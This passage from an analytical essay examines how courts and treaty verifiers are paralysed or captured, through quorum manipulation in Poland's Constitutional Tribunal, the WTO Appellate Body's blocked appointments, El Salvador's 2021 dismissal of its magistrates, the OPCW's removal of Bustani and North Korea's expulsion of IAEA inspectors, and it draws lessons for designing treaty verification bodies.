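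On 22 December the Sejm passed an act that raised the quorum for a full bench to 13, required a two-thirds majority for its rulings, and sent most challenges from state institutions, including groups of MPs, to the full bench. The act took effect on publication six days later. After Rzepliński admitted the two new judges, the Tribunal had 12, one too few under the new rules to hear a challenge to the act.

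A third set of rules followed in July 2016, and the effect of each can be worked out from its quorum and majority.

| Rules | Judges needed for a full bench | Fewest votes that could strike down a law | Absences that stop a bench of 15 | Absences that stop a bench of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act of June 2015 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Amendments of December 2015 | 13 | 9 | 3 | none needed |
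| Act of July 2016 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Under the December rules, a bench of 13 needed nine votes to strike down a law, so five dissenters could save a law that the other eight judges thought unconstitutional. With all 15 seats filled, three judges could stop a case altogether by staying away, while blocking a ruling by vote took six if everyone attended.

The Tribunal could reach the new quorum of 13 only if Duda swore in the October judges or Rzepliński seated at least one of the three December judges whose election had no valid basis. Since Duda was refusing, the quorum put pressure on the Tribunal to accept the other side's judges. Whether or not the drafters planned this, a party that can keep seats empty and also set the quorum can stop a body from working without dismissing anyone.

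Polish officials defended the numbers by pointing to other European courts, and the comparison had some merit. The Czech constitutional court also has up to 15 judges and needs nine votes to annul a statute. But its quorum is ten, and the Venice Commission found that a two-thirds quorum was the most common in Europe. The Commission also noted that under Poland's constitution the Tribunal decides "by a majority of votes", which Polish lawyers had always read as a simple majority. The December rules were also inconsistent. A law could survive in the full bench even if the judges voted 8 to 5 to annul it, and then be annulled 4 to 3 by the panel of seven that heard complaints from individuals.

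The same amendments made the Tribunal schedule these challenges in the order it received them, without exceptions, and wait six months after giving notice before holding a full-bench hearing. The government said it wanted to speed up justice. The Commission found no backlog that would justify the changes, since cases took 21 months on average and only four from 2012 and 2013 were still open. In July 2015, the Tribunal had sent the EU's Court of Justice a question about a pending case. Under a strict queue, it could not have decided anything filed after that case until the answer came back. The Sejm also gave itself the final say on dismissing a judge, on a motion from the judges' general assembly.

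### The judgment the government would not publish

On 14 January 2016 the Tribunal decided to review the December amendments without applying them. It reasoned that the constitution makes the Tribunal's judges subject only to the constitution, while ordinary judges must also follow statutes. The two judges who had just joined dissented, saying that the amendments were in force and bound the Tribunal.

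The dissenters had a point, because a court that chooses which of its procedural rules to follow is hard to hold to any of them. The Venice Commission nevertheless backed the majority. It reasoned that if parliament passed an ordinary law abolishing constitutional review with immediate effect, and the court had to apply that law before reviewing it, nobody could ever strike it down. That seems right, but it supports an exception only for rules that would stop a body from reviewing those same rules. The Tribunal stayed fairly close to that limit, since it kept applying the unchallenged parts of the June 2015 act.

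The 12 judges struck down the amendments on 9 March 2016, with two dissenting. The day before the hearing, the deputy justice minister had described the hearing as a gathering of people who were free to order "espresso and cookies". Prime Minister Beata Szydło refused to publish the judgment in the Journal of Laws, and the Tribunal's rulings normally take legal effect only on publication. Officials in her chancellery later said the judgment lacked the 13 signatures required by the December amendments, which the Tribunal had just struck down. The officials could not tell the Venice Commission's delegation what law allowed them to check for this.

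The Tribunal issued 21 more judgments between April and July. In August the government published these, labelled as issued in breach of the law, but still left out the judgment of 9 March. The Supreme Court's judges had resolved that unpublished rulings were binding, and in August the Supreme Administrative Court applied one, so different parts of the Polish state were now following different versions of the law.

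This could happen because an interested party controlled the final clerical step. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Act on the Constitutional Tribunal* (2016) contrasts this arrangement with the United States, where Supreme Court opinions have legal force as soon as the Court issues them, and with Austria, where an annulment binds the parties once they receive the judgment. Treaty drafters can easily copy this by giving a finding legal effect when the verifier posts it. The main drawback is that nobody outside the verifier can hold back a finding that contains a mistake or a state's secrets, so the verifier needs a good internal procedure for checking drafts.

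### Three days in December 2016

The July 2016 act restored the simple majority and lowered the quorum to 11. In October the Venice Commission judged that 11 was workable as long as the judges met their obligation to attend. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 21.12.2016 regarding the rule of law in Poland* (2016) describes how, within weeks, three judges refused to take part in a case about how the Tribunal chose its president. That left nine, too few for a full bench, so the Tribunal had to decide the case with a bench of five. It adjourned another full-bench hearing on 10 November. On 30 November and 8 December the judges' general assembly also fell short of its quorum, so it couldn't nominate a successor to Rzepliński, whose term was about to end.

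On 19 December Duda signed three new acts, one of which provided for an acting president of the Tribunal, and gave that post to Julia Przyłębska, one of the judges elected a year earlier. On 20 December she admitted the three disputed December judges and called the general assembly for the same day. One judge could not attend and asked for a day's delay, but she refused. Only six judges voted, including the three she had just admitted. The European Commission counted seven others who protested by not taking part, while the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) gives eight. The six voters nominated Przyłębska and Mariusz Muszyński, one of the disputed three, and on 21 December Duda appointed Przyłębska.

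In one day, the number of sitting judges chosen by the new Sejm rose from three of 11 to six of 14. They were still a minority, but the Tribunal's president decided which judges received cases. Rzepliński had used that power for a year to keep out the three disputed judges, and his successor used it to let them in. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that irregularities had tainted the appointments of those three judges and of the new president.

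Controlling the chair can help a captor more than controlling several seats, and the chair is often easier to win. Under the July 2016 act, the judges had to send Duda three candidates for the chair, and each judge had only one vote. The Venice Commission pointed out that three of the 12 judges could therefore get their own candidate onto the list (unless the vote ended in a four-way tie). Duda could then appoint the candidate with the least support. Letting each judge vote for three candidates would have allowed a majority to keep a minority's candidate off the list.

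### The WTO's Appellate Body

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes between governments, lost its quorum without any change in its voting rules. It had seven seats with four-year terms, renewable once, and each appeal needed three members. Member governments fill the seats by consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States blocked a reappointment in 2016 and every new appointment from 2017 on. When the terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals.

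American officials said it had exceeded its powers. They complained that it missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own past rulings as precedent, and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. Other governments shared some of these concerns but wanted to keep filling the seats while they negotiated.

The paralysis helped whichever government had lost a case. A dispute first goes to a panel, and the WTO's members adopt the panel's report unless they all agree to reject it. Adoption is practically certain, because the winner would have to join in rejecting a ruling in its favor. But an appeal suspends adoption until the appeal is decided, and the appeals body cannot decide anything without a quorum. Although the treaty made it almost impossible for one government to block a ruling, it let any government block appointments to the appeals body. In 2020 the European Union, China and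 a number of others agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the agreement binds only those who join.

Poland's Sejm could fill seats with a bare majority, and the party that controlled it got the judges and court president it wanted. At the WTO, a single government could keep every seat empty. Making appointments harder reduces the risk of capture but increases the risk of paralysis, so appointment rules also need a fallback for when nobody can agree.

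### Safeguards and their costs

**Staggered terms.** Poland's constitutional judges serve for nine years and its parliaments sit for four, but five judges' terms ended within about a month in 2015. If the 15 terms had been evenly spaced, a seat would have fallen vacant roughly every seven months. A majority lasting one parliament would have filled six or seven seats, just short of control. A majority that won two elections in a row would have filled 13 or 14, about as many as the government complained of in 2015. Staggering therefore protects against one bad election better than against a lasting majority, and it slows the repair of a captured court just as much as it slows the capture.

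The Venice Commission suggested that, in the long run, Poland's president, parliament and judiciary could each choose a third of the judges. On its own, this might have offered little protection in 2015, because President Duda and the new parliamentary majority came from the same party and would together have chosen two thirds of the judges. Similarly, two verifiers with the same funder offer little more protection than one.

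The Commission therefore also wanted a qualified majority for parliament's share of the appointments. A two-thirds requirement would have stopped Law and Justice, which held 235 of the 460 seats, provided it counted all members and not just the votes cast. When the Sejm passed the first act against the Tribunal on 19 November 2015, three opposition parties walked out and the vote was 268 to 0. That result would meet any threshold based on votes cast, but it falls short of three fifths of all members, which is 276. The drawback of a qualified majority is that a minority can block appointments, as the United States did at the WTO.

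In August 2016 an expert group appointed by the Sejm's speaker proposed that judges should need three fifths of the votes, with a simple majority as the fallback if that failed. A governing party with a simple majority would then only have to wait for the first vote to fail. A fallback encourages compromise only if neither side would prefer it to an agreement. The WTO already had a better fallback for its first-round panels, under which either government can ask the Director-General to appoint the panellists if the two cannot agree within 20 days. The panels kept working after 2019, while the Appellate Body, which had no such rule, stopped. Whoever holds the fallback power also becomes a target for capture. If an interested party holds it, as when President Duda named the Tribunal's acting president, the fallback may be worse than a vacancy.

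A holdover clause keeps members in office until their successors replace them, as at the International Court of Justice. Under the same rule in Poland, the three judges whose terms ended on 6 November 2015 would have stayed while the politicians argued, and the court could have met its quorum of 13. Kropiwnicki would also have had no reason to hurry. At the WTO, the rule would have meant that blocking appointments kept the existing members in their seats, the opposite of what the United States wanted.

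The clause favors whichever side likes the current members. Kida and Romanowski note that the five judges leaving in 2015 were elected in 2006, under an earlier conservative majority, so Law and Justice might have been content never to replace them. A member who stays on only because a government is blocking the successor also has a reason to please that government. Limiting the extension to, say, one year would reduce the problem, but the seat would then fall empty if the successor was still blocked.

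No outsider should be able to keep an elected member from starting work. A treaty can provide that members take office on the day the seat falls vacant and make their declaration in writing to the body itself. This rule would have seated the three October judges on 7 November 2015, but it would also have seated the two whose election had no valid basis, at least until somebody removed them. Automatic entry therefore needs a quick way to challenge an election before a court or panel that can annul it, and Poland had no such procedure.

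The simplest protection against vacancies is to set the quorum as a share of the members in office. With 12 members in office, a two-thirds quorum would have been eight, which the Tribunal could have met throughout 2016. But if the quorum shrinks with the body, a party that can block appointments may wait until only members friendly to it remain and let them decide. The rule therefore needs a fixed minimum, though enough vacancies will eventually leave too few members to meet that too. Under such a rule with a minimum of three, the Appellate Body would have stopped on the same day it did.

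Austria appoints six substitutes to cover absences among the 12 ordinary judges of its constitutional court, a precaution dating back to a crisis in the 1930s that left the court unable to act. Substitutes help only if their appointments are harder to block or control than those of the people they replace. The quorum should also never depend on an outsider. Poland's July 2016 act required the Prosecutor General, who by then was also the Minister of Justice, to attend full-bench cases, so a member of the government could have stopped a hearing by staying away. The equivalent mistake in a treaty would be a rule that the verifier can't decide unless the inspected party's representative is present.

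None of this stops members from boycotting meetings, as three judges did in November 2016. One answer is to follow a failed meeting with a second that has a lower quorum. That would have let the nine remaining judges carry on, but it would also help a chair who wants to leave opponents out. Przyłębska called her assembly for the same day and refused to wait for a judge who couldn't get there. A lower quorum is safe only with a minimum notice period that the chair cannot shorten.

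## Protecting members from removal (El Salvador, 2021)

A majority that can dismiss members doesn't have to wait for vacancies. On 1 May 2021, El Salvador's newly elected Legislative Assembly replaced the country's entire constitutional court in one evening. Poland's governing party never dismissed a constitutional judge. It filled seats as they fell vacant, and it needed thirteen months to install its own president of the Tribunal.

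That court is the Constitutional Chamber, a five-member division of the Supreme Court that decides whether laws and government decrees are constitutional. The Assembly elects the chamber's magistrates for nine-year terms. Earlier Assemblies had chosen one of the five in July 2014 and the other four in November 2018. The Assembly elected in 2021 had a three-year term, so it would normally have filled only the seat due to open in 2023.

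### The rulings behind the removals

Nayib Bukele became president in 2019 without a majority in the Assembly. In February 2020, uniformed soldiers entered the Assembly's meeting room while he was pressing deputies to approve a $109 million security loan. The Chamber suspended the effects of that session and ordered him not to use the army unconstitutionally. During the pandemic, Bukele had the police detain people accused of breaking the lockdown. The Chamber ruled the detentions unconstitutional, and he said he would not obey.

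Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo report in *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*, published in the Salvadoran newspaper El Faro, that the Chamber struck down about a dozen executive orders and other measures in 2020. In a national broadcast that August, Bukele said that if he were a dictator he would have had the magistrates shot. His party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the Assembly's 84 seats in February 2021.

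The deputies' case against the magistrates consisted entirely of complaints about these rulings. They said the magistrates had obstructed the Health Ministry during a pandemic and had turned the Chamber into a "superpower" above the other branches. According to a summary in El Salvador's Press Archive, the removal decree also described the rulings as "unpopular". A court can be wrong about public health, and elected officials have good reason to resent judges who block emergency measures, but the deputies did not accuse any of the five of taking bribes, neglecting cases or being unfit to serve.

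### One evening in San Salvador

The move against the magistrates began at about 5:30 p.m., according to El Salvador Now's *The Bully Who Served Bukele Against the Constitutional Chamber* (2023). One of them, Carlos Sánchez, heard about it by phone at the hospital where his daughter was in intensive care. Three small parties voted with Nuevas Ideas, and the Assembly dismissed all five magistrates and their alternates by 64 votes to 19, with one deputy absent. None of the magistrates had a chance to answer the charges.

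The magistrates of the Constitutional Chamber (Sala de lo Constitucional) replied with a ruling, *Mandamiento judicial de inconstitucionalidad 1-2021* (2021), timed at 8:22 p.m. They held that the dismissal was unconstitutional because it lacked the required procedural guarantees. They added that the executive's displeasure is no reason to dismiss a constitutional judge, as El Diario de Hoy's *La Sala de lo Constitucional detiene el golpe al Judicial* (2021) reported. They also wrote that judicial review normally causes friction with politicians, and that courts avoid it only by keeping quiet about abuses.

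The magistrates were judging their own case, which weakened the ruling however good its reasoning was. But no other court had the authority to decide, and in practice the police settled the matter. At 9:35 p.m. a police officer ordered the guards at the Supreme Court to keep the dismissed magistrates out. The guard who received the order said he couldn't carry it out. Shortly before 11, police escorted the replacements into the building.

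The law required candidates for the Supreme Court to come from a list of 30 prepared by the National Council on the Judiciary. Instead, the leader of the Nuevas Ideas deputies read out five names that his own colleagues had not seen. After a five-minute recess, the Assembly elected all five, including an adviser to the presidency, with 64 votes each.

The Assembly also removed the attorney general, Raúl Melara, citing his ties to an opposition party. At 12:30 a.m., police took control of his offices too. In a statement from the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2021), the UN's expert on judicial independence, Diego García-Sayán, said the decision to remove the magistrates and the attorney general lacked even minimum due process.

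### Why a two-thirds rule did not help

Bukele and the Assembly cited Article 186 of the constitution, which lets the Assembly remove Supreme Court magistrates by a two-thirds vote. Nuevas Ideas had won exactly two thirds of the seats, 56 of 84, in a single election, while Poland's governing party could not reach that threshold.

Raising the threshold to three quarters, or 63 votes, would not have helped either, because the coalition had 64. A threshold of four fifths, or 68 votes, would have stopped the coalition, but it would also have let any 17 deputies protect a corrupt magistrate. The size of a majority may have nothing to do with whether the charges are true.

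It also mattered that the same two thirds could elect the replacements, because a party that can only dismiss members can paralyse the body but not capture it. Nuevas Ideas could both dismiss and replace members, so it captured the Chamber.

As a second protection, Article 186 allows removal only for specific causes already set out in law. Brasil de Fato reported that Bukele quoted this condition to defend the vote. But no Salvadoran law listed any causes, according to *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador*, an analysis on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. Without a list, Article 186 could be read to mean that the Assembly could remove nobody until it passed one, or that it could accept any cause. The Assembly acted on the second reading, and once it had replaced the magistrates, no independent court could correct it.

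### What the new Chamber decided

Melara had been investigating pandemic spending at the health and treasury ministries, and the government's secret negotiations with the MS-13 gang. After he left, prosecutors abandoned several of his investigations into the government. His office gathered evidence, as a treaty verifier does, and the Chamber adjudicated. The Assembly removed him and the Chamber's judges on the same night, so complaints against the government no longer had an independent investigator or judge.

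The new Chamber soon protected its own seats. In two cases about the removals, it held that nobody can challenge the Assembly's dismissal of an official in court, according to *Justicia en pausa*, the Due Process of Law Foundation's study of the Chamber's first hundred days. Earlier Chambers had held since at least 1993 that every act of government was open to review. Like their predecessors, the replacements were ruling on their own seats, but they had the support of the police.

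On 3 September 2021 the Chamber ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term. This ruling is also numbered 1-2021, because the Chamber numbers each type of case separately. Article 152 bars anyone who was president for more than six months of the "immediately preceding" term. Earlier magistrates had concluded that a president had to sit out two terms before returning.

Merino Menjivar (2021), in *When Judges Unbound Ulysses*, explains how the new Chamber got around this. Bukele's first term ran from 2019 to 2024, and is usually read as the preceding term for anyone who wants to be president from 2024. The magistrates counted from the term in which the candidate was running, so the preceding term was the one before 2019, when Bukele was not president. The article would then stop him only when he tried for a third term. They added that voters should be free to choose him. Merino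 Menjivar objects that their reading contradicts several other articles, including one that strips people of their political rights for promoting re-election and another that makes alternation in the presidency unamendable.

*Ruling on Bukele Reelection Prompts US Comparisons to Venezuela* (Gavarrete, Lazo and colleagues, 2021) reported that the electoral tribunal accepted the ruling the next day, although one of its magistrates said the tribunal had never formally met to discuss it. Courts in Bolivia, Costa Rica, Honduras and Nicaragua have also changed presidential term limits by interpretation, so the result alone doesn't prove capture. The stronger evidence is that a majority loyal to Bukele replaced all five magistrates of the chamber that made the ruling without using the legal selection procedure, and four months later the replacements overturned settled case law in his favour.

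Bukele won a second term in February 2024. In July 2025 the Assembly amended the constitution to allow unlimited re-election, so he can run again in 2027. The damage spread to other courts at the end of August 2021, when the Assembly made retirement compulsory for judges over 60 or with more than 30 years' service. The Due Process of Law Foundation's *Muzzled Justice* (2024) describes the capture of the wider justice system. Four of the five dismissed magistrates would still be in office in late 2026 if they had served their full terms. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights agreed to examine their removal only in September 2025, according to El Salvador Now's *IACHR Admits Petition Against El Salvador Over Ouster of Constitutional Chamber Justices* (2025).

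### José Bustani and the chemical weapons inspectorate

Governments have done something similar to the head of a treaty verifier. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000 the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation, a year early, for a second four-year term ending in May 2005. In January 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall him, although he worked for the organisation, not Brazil. In February it asked him to resign, and he refused.

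The United States then proposed a no-confidence motion in the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The motion failed with 17 votes in favor, 5 against and 18 abstentions, because it needed two thirds of all Council members, or 28 votes. The United States next called a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a vote. On 22 April 2002 the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Its rules required only two thirds of the members "present and voting", and abstentions did not count as votes.

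| Rule | Votes needed to remove | Result with 48 votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two thirds of yes and no votes (the Conference's rule) | 37 of 55 | Removed |
| Two thirds, counting abstentions | 66 of 98 | Stays |
| Two thirds of all member states (the Council's type of rule) | 97 of 145 | Stays |

In a letter reproduced in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002), Bustani warned foreign ministers that abstaining would help the motion to remove him, and that a government that wanted him to stay had to vote against it. If 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against it, he would have kept his post. A stricter count would also have protected him, although the strictest count made no difference in El Salvador. No single government can have two thirds of the votes in a treaty with 145 members, so it has to persuade or frighten others.

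The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, cites an OPCW official who said that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the US representative's case to the delegates, instead accuses Bustani of deficit spending, contempt for the Executive Council and arbitrary treatment of staff. Mahley also revealed that on 5 April Bustani had privately offered to give the deputy's job to an American "freely chosen by the United States" if the special session could be avoided. That same day, Bustani wrote to every foreign minister that he would give the biggest contributors no special treatment.

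The financial complaints had some basis. Six months after the vote that removed him, *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the OPCW had repeatedly overestimated its income and had completed only 200 of the 293 inspections planned for 2001. The OPCW's external auditor had been recommending better budgeting since 1998. But the GAO also found that member states owed the OPCW more than $2 million for past inspections, including $1.4 million owed by the United States.

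Bustani thought he was really removed because he had treated all members equally and tried to bring Iraq into the treaty while Washington was preparing for war. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he told the delegates that he had refused one member state's demand for copies of every inspection report, and that his offer to submit to an independent inquiry had been rejected. Washington openly objected that he had volunteered his inspectors for work in Iraq, but how much this counted is harder to establish. A government with several grievances can put the most respectable one first, and an independent inquiry would have been the best way to test whether mismanagement was serious enough to justify dismissal.

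This doesn't prove that the OPCW was captured, and nobody has shown that its findings changed under the next Director-General, Rogelio Pfirter. But the vote showed him and later Directors-General that a large contributor could have them removed for reasons it didn't have to prove.

### The tribunal's judgment

The treaty contains no procedure for removing a Director-General, as the OPCW's legal adviser had told the Council in March. Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision and therefore outside the tribunal's powers. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, and held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative act even when the reasons for it are political.

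The judges called the stated reasons for dismissing Bustani "extremely vague". The Conference's decision referred only to a "lack of confidence" in him. The judges reasoned that officials become vulnerable to pressure and political change if those who appoint them can dismiss them whenever they like. They accepted that grave misconduct might exceptionally justify dismissal, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges, but to the governments that were about to vote on them.

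The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, less what he had already received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. It did not reinstate him. He hadn't asked for that, and Pfirter had held the post since 25 July 2002, six days after Bustani filed his complaint.

The OPCW paid the damages, so all the members, including Brazil, shared the cost, which was small. Before the vote, delegates heard an estimate that ending the contract would cost €217,335, less than half of one percent of a year's budget. Compensation on this scale does not deter a government that wants to remove the head of a verification body. The members did not close the gap in the rules when they chose Pfirter as the successor. The OPCW's *Terms of Appointment of the Director-General* (2002) set his pay and let him resign on six months' notice, but included no procedure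 for removing him.

### Rules that make removal harder to abuse

The treaty itself should list the grounds for removal. El Salvador left them to a later law, which nobody had written by 2021. The International Commission of Jurists' *Summary dismissal of judges is a blow to the Rule of Law* (2021) notes that the UN's principles on judicial independence allow dismissal only for incapacity or for conduct that makes a judge unfit. A verifier's list could add taking money or instructions from a government and deliberately leaking inspection data. It should exclude "loss of confidence" and state that the content of a finding is never a ground for removal. An accuser can still describe a disliked finding as negligence, so the list helps only if someone impartial applies it.

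The decision to remove a member cannot belong to the governments that appoint the members, or to the members themselves. Political bodies can bring the charge and an outside tribunal can decide it, after a hearing for each accused person. International organisations already have such a tribunal for staff disputes. UNESCO wrote its jurisdiction into the Director-General's contract in 1999. The OPCW's lawyers later cited this to argue that Bustani had no right to a hearing, because his contract had no such clause. A clear clause would prevent that argument from being used against a future Director-General. The outside tribunal then becomes a target too, so the parties to the verifier's treaty should have as little say as possible over who sits on it.

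The timing of the review matters as much as the choice of judge. Bustani won his case fifteen months after he lost his job, too late to affect who ran the inspections. Removal should take effect only once the tribunal has confirmed it. The Conference voted a month after the Council did and 24 hours after taking up the proposal, but no independent judge had the power to intervene in that time. In El Salvador, too, a delay alone would only have postponed the removals, because the majority was going to last three years. The tribunal needs a deadline, perhaps 90 days, and if it misses the deadline, the member should stay. It also needs the power to suspend a member on full pay for a limited period, because someone credibly accused of selling inspection data shouldn't have access to the files in the meantime.

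Banning replacements while a challenge is pending makes abuse less rewarding, because a captor who gets a member dismissed gains only an empty seat. It also leaves the seat open for the dismissed member to return. Once Pfirter was in office, restoring Bustani would have meant removing a second Director-General who had done nothing wrong. But an empty seat can suit a captor who wants to paralyse the body, which is another reason to keep members working until the tribunal decides.

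The rules also have to specify who takes charge if the head of the body is suspended. After Bustani's dismissal, his deputy, John Gee, ran the OPCW for three months. An American official had told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove Gee was "the straw that broke the camel's back". Gee may have been impartial, but an interim head who owes the position to the dismissal has an interest in how a challenge to it ends.

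The last protection is a limit on how many members can be removed in a given period. A limit of one magistrate a year would have been too weak in El Salvador, because the Assembly could still have replaced three of the five by May 2023, before the February 2024 election. A limit of one per legislative term would have worked better. Even with the seat due to fall vacant in 2023, the new majority would have had only two of the five. The limit would do harm if one government really had bribed three inspectors at once, so the outside tribunal should be able to lift it. It also can't protect a single Director-General, who has to rely on the other rules.

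Some of these rules might have failed in El Salvador even if the constitution had contained them, because police enforced the Assembly's decision despite the Chamber's ruling against it. A treaty verifier is less exposed to force, because its headquarters is usually in a country with no special interest in the dispute, but it is more exposed to loss of funding. Tenure rules cannot stop a government from withholding its dues.

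### Keeping protected members accountable

Mahley told the delegates that the management of any international organisation needs the support of its members "to survive and thrive". This is a fair objection to strong protection from removal. Governments pay for the inspections, and nearly a third of those planned for 2001 did not take place. If Bustani's mismanagement was to blame, three more years of it would have been a serious drawback of protecting his independence.

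Bustani had privately offered to let Washington choose an American as his deputy, the second-highest post in the inspectorate. Mahley took this as proof that Bustani was unfit for a post that demanded independence. But the offer is also an example of what an official may do when a powerful government can dismiss him, which is why the threat of dismissal is dangerous.

Officials can be held accountable without being dismissed. If a finding is wrong, a review panel can overturn it and leave its author in place. Auditors can examine the accounts every year and publish what they find. A short, non-renewable term limits how long members are stuck with a poor Director-General and removes the temptation to please governments that would vote on a second term. With four-year terms, members would wait about two years on average for a replacement if trouble were equally likely to start at any point.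 That seems tolerable for bad budgeting but not for corruption, which the tribunal would have to deal with sooner.

Another option is to split the two jobs that Bustani held. A chief administrator, whom member states could dismiss fairly easily, would run the budget, and a chief inspector with full protection would sign the findings. A government unhappy with the bookkeeping could then act on it without touching the inspections. But the administrator would control the inspectors' travel money and recruitment, so a government with influence over the administrator could prevent certain inspections.

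## Keeping inspectors' access (North Korea, 2002–03)

Secure appointments and tenure protect a verifier's judgment, but its inspectors still need access to the sites. In late December 2002, North Korea disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, and sent the inspectors home. It had withdrawn from the IAEA in 1994, so it had no vote on who ran the Agency or what the Board decided, but it could still stop inspections because it controlled access to the complex.

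### The discrepancies of 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, which gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. It did so in April 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). The next month it declared a 5-megawatt reactor and a "Radiochemical Laboratory". The laboratory was really a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korean officials showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it all came from damaged fuel rods, reprocessed in a single operation in 1990.

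Plutonium and the waste from extracting it both carry traces of the fuel's time in the reactor. If North Korea's account was true, samples of the two should have matched each other and the reactor's declared history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), it was becoming clear by July 1992 that they did not match. The Agency's analysts concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and had more plutonium than it admitted, but they couldn't tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

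More samples of waste could have narrowed this down. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of a type that usually holds nuclear waste, disguised with planted trees. In September 1992, IAEA officials saw the visible storey of one, a building under military control, and later learned that it had another level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit, objecting that the sites were military and that the Agency was using information from a third party. The Agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that military sites were not exempt. It offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples.

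On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, formally demanded a "special inspection", which lets the Agency go beyond the usual sites when a state's information is inadequate. The Board backed him on 25 February and told him to report within a month. (Fischer gives the deadline as three months, but it is one month in the Agency's own report.) On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's demand, the Board found the country in non-compliance. In June, one day before the notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal.

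For the next year North Korea allowed inspectors to do little more than maintain their seals and cameras. By December 1993 Blix was telling the Board that such limited work no longer gave any meaningful assurance, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In May 1994, while the Agency was still asking to examine the fuel in the declared reactor, the operators unloaded it so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the core's history. This destroyed evidence that might have shown whether North Korea had diverted fuel in earlier years.

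### What the inspectors were watching

In October 1994, North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its reactors and related plants and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors by a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until then. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), handled the deliveries. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze.

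The freeze covered the 5-megawatt reactor, the reprocessing plant, the fuel rod factory and two larger, partly built reactors. By December 2002, two inspectors were living at Yongbyon (Los Angeles Times, 2002), and cameras monitored the site around the clock. The most dangerous material was in a cooling pond, which held more than 8,000 used fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium.

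Inspectors still could not visit the two suspected waste sites. North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only once a significant part of the new reactor project was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. GAO (1998) warned that altering the waste in the meantime could damage critical evidence. The concession was defensible, since stopping plutonium production was more urgent than learning how much North Korea had already made. But it delayed access that the Board had called "essential and urgent", and the Agency never managed to verify the 1992 declaration.

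The inspectors also could not see undeclared sites. In October 2002, American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea at first denied having said so, but later admitted that the programme existed. The IAEA wrote to North Korea on 17 and 18 October to ask whether the American account was accurate, but got no reply. On 14 November, KEDO suspended fuel oil deliveries, starting with the December shipment.

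### Seven weeks from the first cut seal to the referral

The table relies on Mohamed ElBaradei's report to the Board, *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (IAEA, 2002), for events up to the end of December, and on later documents for the rest.

| Date | North Korea | IAEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 December 2002 | Says it will lift the freeze and asks the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | Urges it not to act alone and proposes a meeting of technical experts |
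| 14 December | Says the freeze is not a matter for the IAEA | Asks for time to work out which equipment must stay |
| 21 December | Cuts most seals and disables equipment at the reactor | Sends a list of the equipment that must stay |
| 22 December | Cuts all seals and disables all cameras at the fuel pond | |
| 23–24 December | Cuts seals at the fuel rod factory and the reprocessing plant | Asks on 26 December to reinstall them |
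| 27 December | Orders the inspectors out | Asks for them to stay |
| 31 December | | The last two inspectors leave |
| 10 January 2003 | Announces its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day | |
| 12 February | | The Board reports North Korea to the Security Council |

The Agency's later fact sheet dates the cutting of the first seals to 22 December. ElBaradei's report and a press release issued at the time (IAEA, 2002) both give 21 December, which is more likely to be right.

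North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while about a hundred officials and workers watched. The IAEA later recounted that the inspectors saved the tapes and video cards from all 15 cameras.

On 6 January the Board gave North Korea another chance to cooperate, and it responded by announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. It treated its 1993 notice of withdrawal as only suspended, with one day left to run. The NPT's members have never issued an agreed statement on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Board's resolution of 12 February, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General on the Implementation of the NPT Safeguards* (2003), declared North Korea in "further non-compliance". The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) gives the vote as 31 to 0, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. Two of the 35 members did not vote. Russian diplomats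 called the referral to the UN Security Council premature and said they would have supported it if Washington had opened direct talks with North Korea.

### Why this was not capture

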